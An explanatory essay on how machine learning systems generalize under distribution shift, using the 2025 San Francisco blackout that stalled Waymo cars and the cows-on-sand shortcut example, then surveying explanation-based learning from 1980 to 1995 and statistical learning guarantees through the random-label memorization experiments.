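# How machine learning generalizes to unfamiliar situations, and whether explanations help

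## Generalization, distribution shift and three kinds of explanation

In machine learning, generalization means applying what a system learned from some cases to cases it has not seen before. A spam filter, for example, learns from old emails and then classifies new ones. This usually works well when the new cases resemble the old ones. When they don't, even a system with an excellent record can act in ways its builders never expected, often with no sign that anything is wrong. People bring much more background knowledge to the same cases, meaning what a learner knows about the world before it sees the examples for a task. In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) trace much of the human advantage to common-sense expectations about physics and other people. Since the 1980s, researchers have tried to narrow the gap with explanations, from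 formal proofs to plain written reasons.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at the dead lights with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of intersections, where drivers had to swerve around them.

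Human drivers have a rule for a traffic signal with no lamp lit. In the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook*, the rule is to stop as if every approach had a stop sign, then go on cautiously when it is safe. Drivers also know, without needing a handbook, that the signal is broken rather than showing a fourth color. If the shop windows are dark too, the cause is a power cut and the next signal is probably out as well, so drivers don't need to work out what happened again at every corner.

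In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo said that it designs its cars to follow the handbook rule and treat dark signals as four-way stops, and that they crossed more than 7,000 that Saturday. But a car could also send a request for a remote worker to confirm that crossing was safe, and then it waited for the reply. According to Waymo's filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission (2026), signals were failing from noon without much trouble for the cars. At around 5 p.m., requests began to run far above their usual volume and replies slowed down, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of those stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

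KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both put the number of stalled cars above 1,500. Both seem to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars, and not all of the stops happened at dark signals. Still, SFCTA counted at least three cars that got in the way of emergency services, with one ambulance delayed for 40 minutes, and KQED reported that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline.

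Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right, and it affects what the case can illustrate, because the fleet had encountered single dark signals before but not hundreds at once. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step out of caution during its early deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages. By March 2026, KQED reported, the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. Waymo can now mark a whole region as blacked out and send that information to the cars, which reduces the number of confirmation requests. In effect, the company tells the cars what a human driver would infer from dark shop windows.

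That repair covers power cuts, but Waymo's cars have also had trouble in other conditions. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways because its cars kept entering active construction zones. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the department said that one of these entries came after earlier restrictions and fixes for similar incidents. A week later, Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that flooded streets had stranded several cars during a storm. A fix for dark traffic signals would not obviously help in a flood, though neither story establishes how much of the trouble lay in learned behavior.

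### What changes when the situation changes

The training distribution is the mix of situations that the training examples came from, including how often each occurs. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs systematically from that mix. A distribution shift is a change between the situations a system trained on and those it encounters in use. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this condition as $P_{\text{train}}(X,Y) \neq P_{\text{deploy}}(X,Y)$, where $X$ is the input and $Y$ is the right answer.

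The inequality shows that something changed, but not what. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several possibilities. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, for instance because a camera's pictures get darker. In a label shift, the proportions of the answers change, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. In a concept shift, the same inputs call for different answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also lists subpopulation shift, where the proportions of groups already in the data change. The blackout comes closest to this last kind, since dark signals were rare before it and normal during it.

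No training set guarantees good behavior after every possible shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that success depends on some relation between the old environments and the new one, and that someone has to assume that relation. Every learner has such assumptions built in, whether or not anyone has written them down. They are called inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to one rule over others that fit the same examples equally well. Ilievski and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that separates oranges from avocados by color alone, although other features would also work. Researchers who encode knowledge as logic state their assumptions explicitly. Luciano Serafini and Frank van Harmelen, two contributors to Hammer, Ilievski and colleagues' *Generalization by People and Machines*, use both "background knowledge" and "inductive biases" to mean sentences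 in a logical language.

Ideally, a system generalizes gracefully, meaning that it acts sensibly on an unfamiliar input, or at least fails mildly and signals the failure. *TrustMix* (2026) offers a method for making failures milder. The method takes a finished model and a score for how far an input lies from the training distribution. As the score rises, it moves the model's prediction toward a fallback that the user chose in advance. *TrustMix* states that even a perfect score would not determine what to predict. The Waymo cars also had a fallback, which was to stop and send a request. This works well for one car on a quiet evening, but with hundreds of cars and too few people to answer, the stopped cars blocked the street.

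### Cows on sand

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues describe a now-standard thought experiment in which a neural network learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures come from green pastures and most of the camel pictures from deserts, so the network can do well by classing green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow at the beach. Ground color is a shortcut here, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) showed that real networks make the same mistake with cows on beaches.

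A hypothetical example shows why training does not prevent this. Suppose a learner trains on 100 photographs, of which 48 show cows on grass, 47 show camels on sand, two show cows on sand and three show camels on grass. It could learn to classify them by animal shape, so that a hump means camel, or by ground color, so that green means cow. If it reads shapes perfectly, the shape rule gets all 100 photographs right and the color rule gets 95.

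If 95 of 100 new photographs instead show a cow on sand or a camel on grass, the shape rule still classifies all 100 correctly, but the color rule is right only about the five with the usual pairing.

A five-point difference on the training set therefore becomes a 95-point difference after the shift. The training difference would likely be smaller in practice, because shapes are hard to read when the animal is far off, lying down or half behind a fence. If the learner misreads six animals in every hundred, whatever the ground, the shape rule scores 94 in training, and a learner that chooses by training score alone will pick ground color. Worse, a learner with enough memory can use ground color and store the five exceptions, which gives a perfect training score but no protection against the shift.

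| Rule | Right on 100 training photographs | Right on 100 new photographs, grounds swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Animal shape, read perfectly | 100 | 100 |
| Animal shape, six in a hundred misread | 94 | 94 |
| Ground color | 95 | 5 |
| Ground color plus five memorized exceptions | 100 | 5 |

Testing the model on held-back photographs from the same mix would not expose the problem, because the color rule would get about 95% of those right as well. Arjovsky and colleagues criticize the common practice of shuffling all the data before splitting it into training and test sets. Shuffling makes the two sets alike and discards the record of what varies from one source to another. If 80% of the pictures of cows from one country show them on grass, and 90% of those from another country do, the difference is a hint that grass is not part of what defines a cow.

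*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) measures the size of the shift by the smallest ratio of training probability to test probability among events that are reasonably common in the test distribution. In the example, the unusual pairing has the smallest ratio, 1/19, because its probability is 5% in training and 95% in the test. A rule's error rate after the swap can therefore be at most 19 times its error rate over the whole training distribution. The color rule reaches that limit, with error rates of 5% before the swap and 95% after it. To be sure of at most 10% errors after the swap, a learner would need a rule that errs on no more than about 0.5% of photographs from the original mix, and a sample of 100 is too small to establish a rate that low. If the training distribution had contained no cows on sand and no camels on grass, the ratio would be zero and the argument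 would set no limit on errors after the swap. According to the paper, most cases that people care about in practice have a ratio of zero.

One fair objection is that the five odd photographs already show that grass isn't what makes something a cow. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) argues this for the original version of the example, where grass cannot be "cow" if it appears with cows only 80% of the time. But the same paper concedes that so strict a standard can also throw out good cues. If a few pictures without cows are mislabeled "cow", a learner that tolerates no exceptions will start to discard the features of cows too. Telling an informative exception from a labeling error takes knowledge that isn't in the photographs. Someone who knows that a cow keeps its shape when it walks off the grass doesn't need the exceptions to rule out grass.

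### Three things called an explanation

An explanation might supply that kind of knowledge, but people use the word for quite different things.

An explanation can be an account of why an answer is right in the world. For example, an animal is a cow because of its build and parentage, and it stands on grass because farmers keep cows there. Such an account could help with a new case because it identifies what stays the same when the surroundings change. Arjovsky and colleagues make this link when they tie stable descriptions of an object to the causal question "Why is it a cow?" A learner able to use the account would choose shape over ground color, even if it had never seen a cow on sand. This is a demanding requirement, because the account has to be true and the learner has to connect a word like "build" with something in the pixels.

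An explanation of why a model gave an answer, by contrast, helps with a new case only if someone acts on it. For the color rule, the correct explanation mentions green pixels and no animal. A person who reads it can foresee the mistake at the beach, and can then collect different photographs or decline to use the model.

Another kind of explanation gives the reason for a rule. The handbook doesn't say why its rule for dark signals exists, but it's easy to see that drivers need an order everyone can anticipate when no signal assigns priority. Knowing the reason could help in situations the rule's wording doesn't cover. Waymo noted that police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections during the outage, and a driver who understands the purpose of a four-way stop will follow the officer. Similarly, the confirmation step was meant as a precaution, but it is no longer cautious to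 wait in the middle of an intersection for an answer that isn't coming. However, a learner that works from a rule's purpose can also wrongly conclude that an exception is justified.

An explanation can give a good reason for a label without describing how the network arrived at it. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what a person would give, and faithfulness is how well it matches what actually drove the model's output. For a network that uses the color rule, "it has the build of a cow" is plausible but unfaithful, while "the lower half of the picture is green" is faithful, though most people would find it an odd reason to call something a cow. One check is to paste the same cow onto sand. If the label flips to "camel", the animal's build did not determine the label. For someone judging whether the network will cope with beach pictures, the plausible explanation is worse than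 none, because it wrongly suggests that it will. Even a faithful explanation for one picture may not apply to the next, since the network may respond to other cues there.

Two comparisons can test whether explanations help in any of these ways. The first is between a system that learns from explanations and the same system given only more examples, to see which acts more sensibly on unfamiliar inputs. The second is between people who receive an explanation of a model and people who have only watched its answers, to see who better predicts its behavior on new inputs.

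## Programs that learned by explaining a single example, 1980 to 1995

The first programs that learned from explanations grew out of a problem with learning from examples alone. In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learner with no inductive bias cannot generalize (Ellman, *Explanation-Based Learning*, 1987).

To classify objects it hasn't seen, a learner needs some preference among the rules that fit its examples. Suppose objects differ only in whether they are red, heavy or fragile. There are eight possible objects and 256 ways to sort them into those that can safely bear a load and those that can't. A learner that has seen five of the objects, with the right answers, can rule out all but eight of the sortings. For each of the three unseen objects, four of the remaining sortings put it on the safe side and four on the unsafe side, so a learner with no preference among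 them has no basis for an answer. Seeing a sixth object with its answer would settle only that object and leave a tie for the other two.

Usually a program's bias had little to do with its subject. A designer might restrict the vocabulary for describing examples, or allow only rules that join features with "and". Ellman points out that such a restriction is hard to judge in advance because it doesn't translate into a statement about the world. A furniture maker could dispute a statement like "end tables weigh 5 units" before the program had seen any tables. In the early 1980s Mitchell, Gerald DeJong and others proposed using such knowledge about the world to guide generalization. They gave the program a domain theory, which is background knowledge written as explicit rules from which the program can build proofs.

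Ellman illustrates the idea with the card game hearts, in which players try not to win tricks that contain hearts. A student watches a teacher who must follow an eight of hearts and, holding the queen, seven, four and two, plays the seven. The student reasons that the trick is worth losing, that high cards are a liability later, and that the seven is the highest heart certain to lose. This reasoning doesn't depend on the score or on its being the fourth trick, so the student can drop those details and keep a general rule: when a trick contains hearts, play the highest legal card certain to lose. Two tricks later, the rule selects the eight of spades, in a suit the student never saw the teacher play.

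People also seem to learn general rules from single examples, but Ellman notes that the researchers cited no experiments showing that they do. Ellman's best evidence is that textbooks show one worked design and then ask students for a slightly different one.

### A box on an end table

Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, turned the idea into a general procedure. They tried it on a problem called SAFE-TO-STACK, in which a program must learn when it can safely stack one object on another. The procedure takes four inputs.

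| Input | What it supplies | In the stacking problem |
|---|---|---|
| Goal concept | A definition of the thing to learn | Object *x* can go on *y* if *y* is not fragile or *x* is lighter than *y* |
| Training example | One case that fits the definition | A red box of volume 1 and density 0.1 on a blue end table |
| Domain theory | Rules and facts for building a proof | Weight is volume times density; an object is lighter than another if it weighs less; an end table weighs 5 by default; 0.1 is less than 5 |
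| Operationality criterion | The terms that the learned rule may use | Terms that describe examples, such as volume, density and color, and easy tests such as "less than" |

The program already has a correct definition of safe stacking, so without the operationality criterion it would have nothing to learn. The criterion requires it to find a definition in terms it can check quickly when it is given two objects.

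The procedure then has two steps, explaining and generalizing. To explain the example, the program proves that the box and table satisfy the goal concept:

1. The box has volume 1 and density 0.1, so it weighs 0.1.
2. The other object is an end table, so it weighs 5.
3. Since 0.1 is less than 5, the box is lighter than the table.
4. Since the box is lighter, it can safely go on the table.

The proof uses three facts from the example: the box's volume, its density, and that the lower object is an end table. It doesn't use the facts that the box is red, that the table is blue, who owns each object, or even that the upper object is a box, so the learned rule leaves these out.

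At this point the program has found the relevant features but not their permissible values. A rule for boxes of volume exactly 1 and density exactly 0.1 would be nearly useless. To find the general conditions, the program works backward from the goal through the proof, asking at each rule what must hold for that rule to deliver its conclusion. Mitchell and colleagues call this regressing the goal through the proof. It runs as follows, with $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the two weights, $v$ for the upper object's volume and $d$ for its density:

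$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{SAFE-TO-STACK}(x,y)\\
\Leftarrow\;&\text{LIGHTER}(x,y)\\
\Leftarrow\;&\text{WEIGHT}(x,w_1)\land\text{WEIGHT}(y,w_2)\land w_1<w_2\\
\Leftarrow\;&\text{VOLUME}(x,v)\land\text{DENSITY}(x,d)\land\text{ENDTABLE}(y)\land v\,d<5
\end{aligned}
$$

The goal definition includes two conditions that can make stacking safe, and the program follows only the one used in the example, that the object is lighter than the table. The rule for "lighter" then replaces this condition with a comparison of two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. In the last line, the rule for computing weight replaces $w_1$ with $v$ times $d$, and the default for end tables replaces $w_2$ with 5. Every term in that line satisfies the operationality criterion, so the program stops there. It has learned that an object can go on an end table if its volume times its density is less than 5.

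Several earlier programs had generalized more simply, by replacing the particular names in a proof with variables. Mitchell and colleagues show that this method fails here, because a rule that let volume and density take any value would approve a lead block as well as an empty carton. Working backward through the proof shows that the two quantities can vary only if their product stays below 5.

A program that looked only for features common to many examples would have had trouble finding that product. Mitchell and colleagues observe that such programs usually try simple features before complicated ones, so this one would first have had to test a vast number of irrelevant ones, perhaps including whether the two objects' owners were of different sexes. The explaining program never generates these features, because nothing in its theory connects an object's owner to its weight.

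For the same reason, the mistake with the cow pictures can't arise here in its usual form. Suppose every box the program saw on an end table was red. A learner that looks for regularities could conclude that a box must be red to be stacked safely. The program's proof is the same whether all the boxes in the training distribution are red or only a tenth of them are, so the proportion doesn't affect the rule.

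### Boxes and tables outside the example

A green crate with volume 20 and density 0.2 weighs 4, so the rule allows it on an end table, even though it has 20 times the volume of the training box and a different color. The rule generalizes well beyond the example, and this generalization is correct if the theory is correct.

The rule doesn't cover a crate with volume 30 and density 0.2, which weighs 6. The stack could still be safe if the table is sturdy, which would satisfy the other half of the goal definition, but the program never explained an example of that kind. The rule also doesn't cover the original light box on a workbench, since it applies only to end tables. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the learned rule is typically narrower than the goal concept, because it covers only cases to which the same proof applies.

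Narrow rules are inconvenient, but when none applies, the program can detect this and either return to the domain theory for a new proof or refer the case to a person. The ground-color rule for cows and camels gives an answer for every picture, so it never triggers this fallback.

Suppose an end table is made of thin bamboo, is fragile and weighs 3. The green crate weighs 4, which is below 5, so the rule still classifies the stack as safe. But the crate is heavier than the fragile table, so the stack is unsafe by the program's own definition. Each step of the proof follows correctly from the theory, but the theory contains a false statement about this table, and the program carries that error into its conclusion without any warning.

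The program might even have the information it needs. If it knows the bamboo table's volume and density, its theory also implies that the table weighs 3, so the same theory gives one object two weights. Mitchell and colleagues use end tables to illustrate this conflict. The learned rule hides the conflict because it contains the number 5 and doesn't use the table's density. In a review of Steven Minton's book *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, the computer scientist Roland Zito-Wolf (1991) later asked whether a program should always expand its rules this far, and whether in SAFE-TO-STACK it would be better for the program to work out the weights afresh each time. A rule such as "put the lighter object on top" would have handled the bamboo table correctly, provided the program gave measurements priority over defaults. But it would also have been slower to apply, and the purpose of learning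 the rule was to make the program faster.

The bamboo table is a fairly pure example of an out-of-distribution input, since it breaks an assumption that held for the training example. Proof doesn't protect against such inputs, but it does make the assumption easy to find, because the faulty line is written in the theory, where anyone can read and correct it.

### Theories that people could not write

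Mitchell and colleagues' procedure required a theory strong enough to prove that the training example fits the goal. They said this requirement was unrealistic for most learning tasks outside the laboratory, and they described what could go wrong.

A program can't construct the proof if its theory is incomplete. For example, no economic theory is good enough to prove why a given stock doubled within a year. Such a theory might still suggest that the company's cash reserves matter and that its president's middle initial doesn't, but a program that generalizes only from proofs can't use that guidance.

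An intractable theory contains the answer in principle, but proving it takes too much computation. For example, the rules of chess determine whether moving the king's pawn two squares is a good opening, but no computer of the time could have worked through the proof. People get by with approximations, such as the idea that a king with many friendly pieces around it is safe, and then have to judge when an approximation stops holding. Inconsistent theories, like the one that implies two different weights for the bamboo table, are hard to avoid because practical knowledge is full of default assumptions.

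Writing more rules would not easily fix incompleteness. For the cow pictures, someone would have to write rules that lead from pixels to legs and horns, for every pose and every kind of light. SAFE-TO-STACK needed no such rules because the researchers had described the world in words like "box" and "density" before the program started.

Researchers looked for methods that required less than a proof. Patrick Winston's ANALOGY program learned to recognize cups by their function, as stable, liftable objects that can hold liquid. It stored familiar objects with notes on what causes what, rather than general rules. For example, a brick's flat bottom explained why a cup with a flat bottom would stand. Mitchell and colleagues object that one brick doesn't establish a general law about flat bottoms, and that the program in effect assumed one. Kass (1989), in *Adaptation-Based Explanation*, took a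 similar approach to unexpected events in stories, using a program that adapted stored explanations when none fitted. These methods cover more cases than proof does, but they lack the guarantee that made proof attractive.

### Whether deduction teaches anything new

Critics also argued that a program of this kind learns nothing, because everything in the stacking rule follows from the theory the program started with. Mitchell and colleagues accept the point but call it "somewhat misleading". In principle, the best strategy in chess follows from the rules, but a beginner who knows the rules still has more to learn.

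The reply works for chess because the rules of chess are complete and never change. It shows that deduction can make knowledge usable, but a program that has to act in unfamiliar situations often lacks a fact that it cannot deduce, such as the weight of a bamboo table. Zito-Wolf similarly objects that treating "explanation" as a synonym for "proof" excludes much of what people learn from experience, such as what usually happens after an action and which categories are worth having.

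Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that if the conclusions are already in the theory, the program doesn't in principle need an example. It could derive every possible design for a cup from the definition of a cup, but it would spend most of its time on cups that nobody has ever made. The example directs the effort toward cases that actually occur. The training distribution therefore still matters in explanation-based learning, because it determines which true rules the program learns, though not whether a rule is true.

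### Learned rules that slow a program down

The learned rules added no new facts, so their value lay in saving time, but they could slow the program down instead. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, stated that a rule is worthwhile only if applying it saves more time in total than the program spends checking whether it applies.

A correct rule can fail this test. For example, a planning program might check a rule at 1,000 decision points, taking 2 milliseconds each time, or 2 seconds in all. If the rule applies at 10 of those points and saves 100 milliseconds each time, it saves 1 second, so the program takes 1 second longer than it would without the rule.

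Minton's planning system, PRODIGY, therefore derived rules from its own successes and failures, estimated how much time each rule saved, and discarded those that took more time to use than they saved. According to Zito-Wolf, it typically kept only about 20% of its rules. With those rules, it solved problems two to three times as fast as before in three test domains: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling a workshop. This was close to the speed it reached with hand-written rules. Most of the useful rules came from explaining failures rather than successes. The results also depended on the training problems, which Minton had to arrange from easy to hard.

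Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, found the same trouble in Soar, a program meant as a basis for general intelligence. Soar learns by storing the result of each solved subproblem as a new rule, or "chunk". Learning cut the number of steps at least fivefold in all eight tasks they measured, but four of the tasks took longer in total. A magic-square puzzle needed less than a sixth as many steps, but each step took about 25 times as long, so the puzzle took four times as long to solve.

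The extra computation came from matching, which means checking whether a rule applies. For example, a rule might apply when a path of several links connects two points on a map. To check it, the program has to try the possible paths. If every point connects to three others, there are up to 9 candidate paths of two links and up to 729 of six links. Tambe and colleagues proposed restricting the language of Soar's rules so that the time needed to match each chunk would grow only in proportion to its length. People then had to describe some tasks more clumsily.

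Tambe and colleagues found only these four slow tasks among several dozen in Soar's history, so slowdowns caused by individual rules that need a lot of computation were rare. But *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* explains that a program can also slow down because it has accumulated so many rules that each need little. Holder (1992) described a typical curve in which performance rises to a single peak and then gradually declines as a program keeps learning. Holder also found this curve in programs that learn from many examples.

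PRODIGY's estimates of how much time a rule saved were not reliable either. Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *COMPOSER*, pointed out that it based each estimate on one example and ignored the way rules interact. If two rules steer the planner away from the same dead end, for instance, the second takes time without saving any. They report that the planner could be as much as ten times slower than with no learning. Their system, COMPOSER, estimated each candidate rule's benefit over a series of problems without acting on the rule, and adopted it only once the statistics showed a benefit at a chosen level of confidence. It did better than the rival methods in all three domains they tried, including one where it correctly adopted no rules.

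Gratch and DeJong's definition of a planner's utility has a consequence for unfamiliar situations:

$$\text{Utility}(\text{planner}) = -\sum_{\text{problems}} \text{Cost}(\text{planner},\text{problem})\times \Pr(\text{problem})$$

The last factor is the probability of meeting each problem. A learned rule can be true everywhere but worth keeping only for a certain mix of problems. In the example with 1,000 decision points, the rule that lost a second overall would save three seconds if it applied at 50 points instead of 10. Deciding whether to keep a rule therefore means generalizing from past problems to future ones, and that decision is vulnerable to distribution shift even though the rule itself has been proved correct.

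Even so, the utility problem seems less damaging than the lack of good theories. A slow planner still gives correct answers, and researchers found workable remedies within a few years, but nobody found a way to write a complete theory of ordinary objects.

### Theories combined with data

If the theory is imperfect, examples might correct it. Mitchell and colleagues expected that most practical systems would need both a theory and examples, and they described an early attempt, Michael Lebowitz's program UNIMEM. It searched the voting records of members of Congress for patterns, such as midwesterners supporting farm subsidies, then tried to explain each pattern from a theory of politics, which helped to weed out coincidences. A program of this kind could have noticed that cows tend to appear with grass, then failed to find any reason why grass should make an animal a cow.

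Neural networks offered a closer combination of rules and examples. In 1990 Geoffrey Towell, Jude Shavlik and Michiel Noordewier presented KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks), which translates a domain theory into the starting state of a network. Each rule becomes a unit that switches on when the rule's conditions hold. Training on examples then adjusts the strengths of the connections, so enough data can correct a wrong rule. The researchers used 106 short stretches of DNA, half of which were promoters, the sites where a cell begins to read a gene. When each sequence was tested after training on the other 105, KBANN misclassified 4 and a standard network misclassified 8. The rough theory clearly improved accuracy, though the sample was small. Since the test and training sequences came from the same collection, the result doesn't show how well KBANN would classify sequences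 unlike those it was trained on.

People still had to write the rules for KBANN. Sebastian Thrun and Mitchell removed that requirement in the early 1990s with explanation-based neural networks, in which the domain theory consists of networks trained on earlier tasks. For example, a robot might first learn to predict the effects of its actions, then use those predictions to explain why a particular action succeeded.

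An explanation in this system is a set of slopes. The program runs a training example through the older networks and calculates how much their prediction would change if each input changed slightly. It then trains a new network to match both the right answer and those slopes, by minimizing

$$E=\sum_i\left[\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2+\mu_i\sum_j\left(\frac{\partial A}{\partial x_j}(x_i)-\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x_i)\right)^2\right]$$

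Here $f$ is the new network, $A$ is the older networks' prediction, $y_i$ is the right answer for example $x_i$, and $j$ runs over the inputs. The weight $\mu_i$ shrinks as the older networks' prediction for $x_i$ gets further from $y_i$, so the slopes count for less where the theory is evidently wrong.

In the stacking problem, if the older networks predict the margin of safety on an end table, $5 - v\,d$, then for the training box, with volume 1 and density 0.1, the slope is −0.1 for volume, −1 for density and zero for color. Training would penalize a new network that relied on color, because its slope for color wouldn't be zero, even though a single red box can't rule color out. The slopes play roughly the same role as the proof in the symbolic program, except that they apply only near each example and, because of the numerical weights, can be outweighed by data. Researchers returned to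 similar penalties from 2017, when they began to train networks against people's markings of the relevant evidence.

In experiments with robots, Thrun and Mitchell's networks needed fewer examples than ordinary networks trained from scratch, and the advantage was largest when examples were scarce. The quality of their theory depended on the earlier tasks that produced it. If all the heavy boxes in those tasks had been red, the older networks would have had a slope for color, and the new network would have learned this shortcut as an explanation. The weight $\mu_i$ would not reveal the problem as long as the training examples came from the same world, because the older networks' predictions would be right there. Later systems drew their background knowledge from pretraining on far larger and more varied data, which makes any single coincidence like this less likely to persist.

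## Statistical guarantees and the shortcuts behind them, 1984 to 2022

Thrun and Mitchell's networks could not prove their answers, and neither could any other program that learned mainly from examples. Statistical learning theory instead gives a probability that the rule such a program chooses will do well on new cases, based on the number of rules it could have chosen and the number of examples it saw. This doesn't require anyone to write down facts about boxes or tables, but the new cases have to come from the training distribution.

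### How many examples are enough

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces the simplest guarantees of this kind to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work. Suppose a learner picks a rule from a finite set, $H$, that gets all $m$ of its training examples right. A rule is bad if it errs on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training distribution. The learner might pick a bad rule that gets all $m$ examples right by luck.

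A bad rule gets a random example right with probability less than $1-\varepsilon$. It therefore gets $m$ independent examples right with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Since there are at most $|H|$ bad rules, the probability that any of them passes is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep this below a chosen risk $\delta$, it is enough to have

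$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

For a million rules, a maximum error of 5% and 99% confidence, the formula gives (13.8 + 4.6)/0.05, or about 370 examples. A billion rules would take only about 510, because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of rules.

The formula also shows how much an inductive bias can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose objects have 20 yes-or-no features, which makes about a million possible objects. If a learner considers only rules that join features with "and", where each feature must be present, must be absent or doesn't matter, it has about 3.5 billion rules to choose from and needs about 530 examples. For a learner that considers every possible way of sorting the objects, the formula gives more than 14 million examples, many times the number of possible objects.

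The smaller set is useful only if it contains a good rule. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the theory can't determine whether it does, and that this depends partly on what people know about the subject. For infinite sets of rules, such as all the straight lines that could divide a chart in two, the theory replaces the number of rules with their capacity, which is roughly how flexibly they can fit any labels. A guarantee for every distribution is possible only if the capacity is finite.

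In all these results, the guaranteed error rate is an average over the training distribution, so the errors could all fall on one kind of example, such as cows standing on sand. The ground-color rule from the cow example meets a 5% guarantee and still fails when the grounds are swapped. More training examples from the same mix would make the 5% figure more certain but would not change how the rule classifies cows on sand.

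### What "no free lunch" rules out

The guarantee depended on restricting the rules, and the no-free-lunch theorem shows that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. According to Ilievski and colleagues, statistical learners without prior knowledge all generalize equally well on average across all distributions.

The red, heavy and fragile objects from the 1980s example show why. After a learner has seen how five objects are sorted, half of the sortings still possible put each of the other three in one group, and half put it in the other. Any learner therefore gets an average of 1.5 of those three right, and would get the same average if it reversed all its answers. Sterkenburg and colleagues also cite a textbook version of the theorem, in which every learning algorithm has some distribution on which it will probably learn a rule with a high error rate.

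Some learners can still be better than others in practice. The average weights every conceivable world equally, including worlds in which an animal's shape has nothing to do with its species. In the actual world, a learner that favors shape can do much better than one that favors the opposite of what shape suggests.

General guarantees are still possible despite the theorem. The formula for $m$ holds for any finite set of rules and any distribution. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that such a guarantee concerns finding a nearly best rule within whichever set the designer chose. The theorem does rule out a learner that succeeds everywhere without assumptions, even when training and test cases come from the same distribution.

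### A bound for a changed situation

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained in one setting should do well in another. Write $S$ for the source, where the labeled examples come from, and $T$ for the target, where people will use the rule. Leaving aside the extra terms for estimating from limited samples, their bound for any rule $h$ in the set is

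$$\text{error}_T(h) \;\le\; \text{error}_S(h) + d(S,T) + \lambda$$

The distance $d(S,T)$ is the largest change, from source to target, in how often any two rules in the set disagree. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest total error that any single rule in the set achieves across both settings.

For the cow photographs, suppose the set contains only the ground-color rule and a shape rule that reads shape perfectly. They disagree on 5% of the original photographs and on 95% after the swap, so the distance is 90 percentage points. The shape rule makes no mistakes in either setting, so $\lambda$ is zero. The bound for the color rule is 5% + 90% + 0%, or 95%, which is exactly its error rate after the swap. The bound for the shape rule is 90%, though its actual error rate is zero. The inequality correctly shows that a rule could fail badly after the swap, but it helps little in choosing between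 the two.

A builder can estimate the source error from the labeled training data. Estimating the distance requires photographs from the new place but no labels, because it depends only on how often two rules disagree. But $\lambda$ includes errors in the new place, so estimating it requires labels from there.

For example, two hospitals might take X-rays that look much the same, while one diagnoses pneumonia from the image and the other from a laboratory test. The distance between the two sets of images would be close to zero, but there might be no single rule that matches both hospitals' diagnoses. Someone with only unlabeled images from the second hospital couldn't detect this. They would have to collect some diagnoses there or assume, as people safely can for cows, that a shared rule exists.

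### Networks that can memorize noise

By the mid-2010s, theorists had trouble explaining why neural networks succeeded even on familiar kinds of input. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed the difficulty with a simple experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They gave random labels to the training pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, such as cats, frogs and trucks. One truck might be labeled "cat" and the next "frog", so learning these labels could not help a network classify new pictures. They then trained the same kind of network, with the same settings, as they had used with the correct labels.

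| Labels and training method | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, with two standard techniques against overfitting | 100% | 89.05% |
| True labels, without them | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random labels, without them | 100% | 9.78% |

The network memorized all the random labels but did no better on new pictures than guessing, which is right 10% of the time. On ImageNet, which has over a million training photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Training on random labels took only slightly longer than training on true ones.

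The older explanation is that a network generalizes because it can learn only a limited set of rules. But a network that can fit any labeling of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures can learn at least $10^{50{,}000}$ rules, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 115,000. With 50,000 examples, the formula for $m$ then guarantees only that the error rate is below 230%, which is true of any network. Yet the same network, trained in the same way on true labels, classified about 86% of new pictures correctly. Its capacity can't explain this accuracy, because its capacity is the same whether the labels are true or arbitrary.

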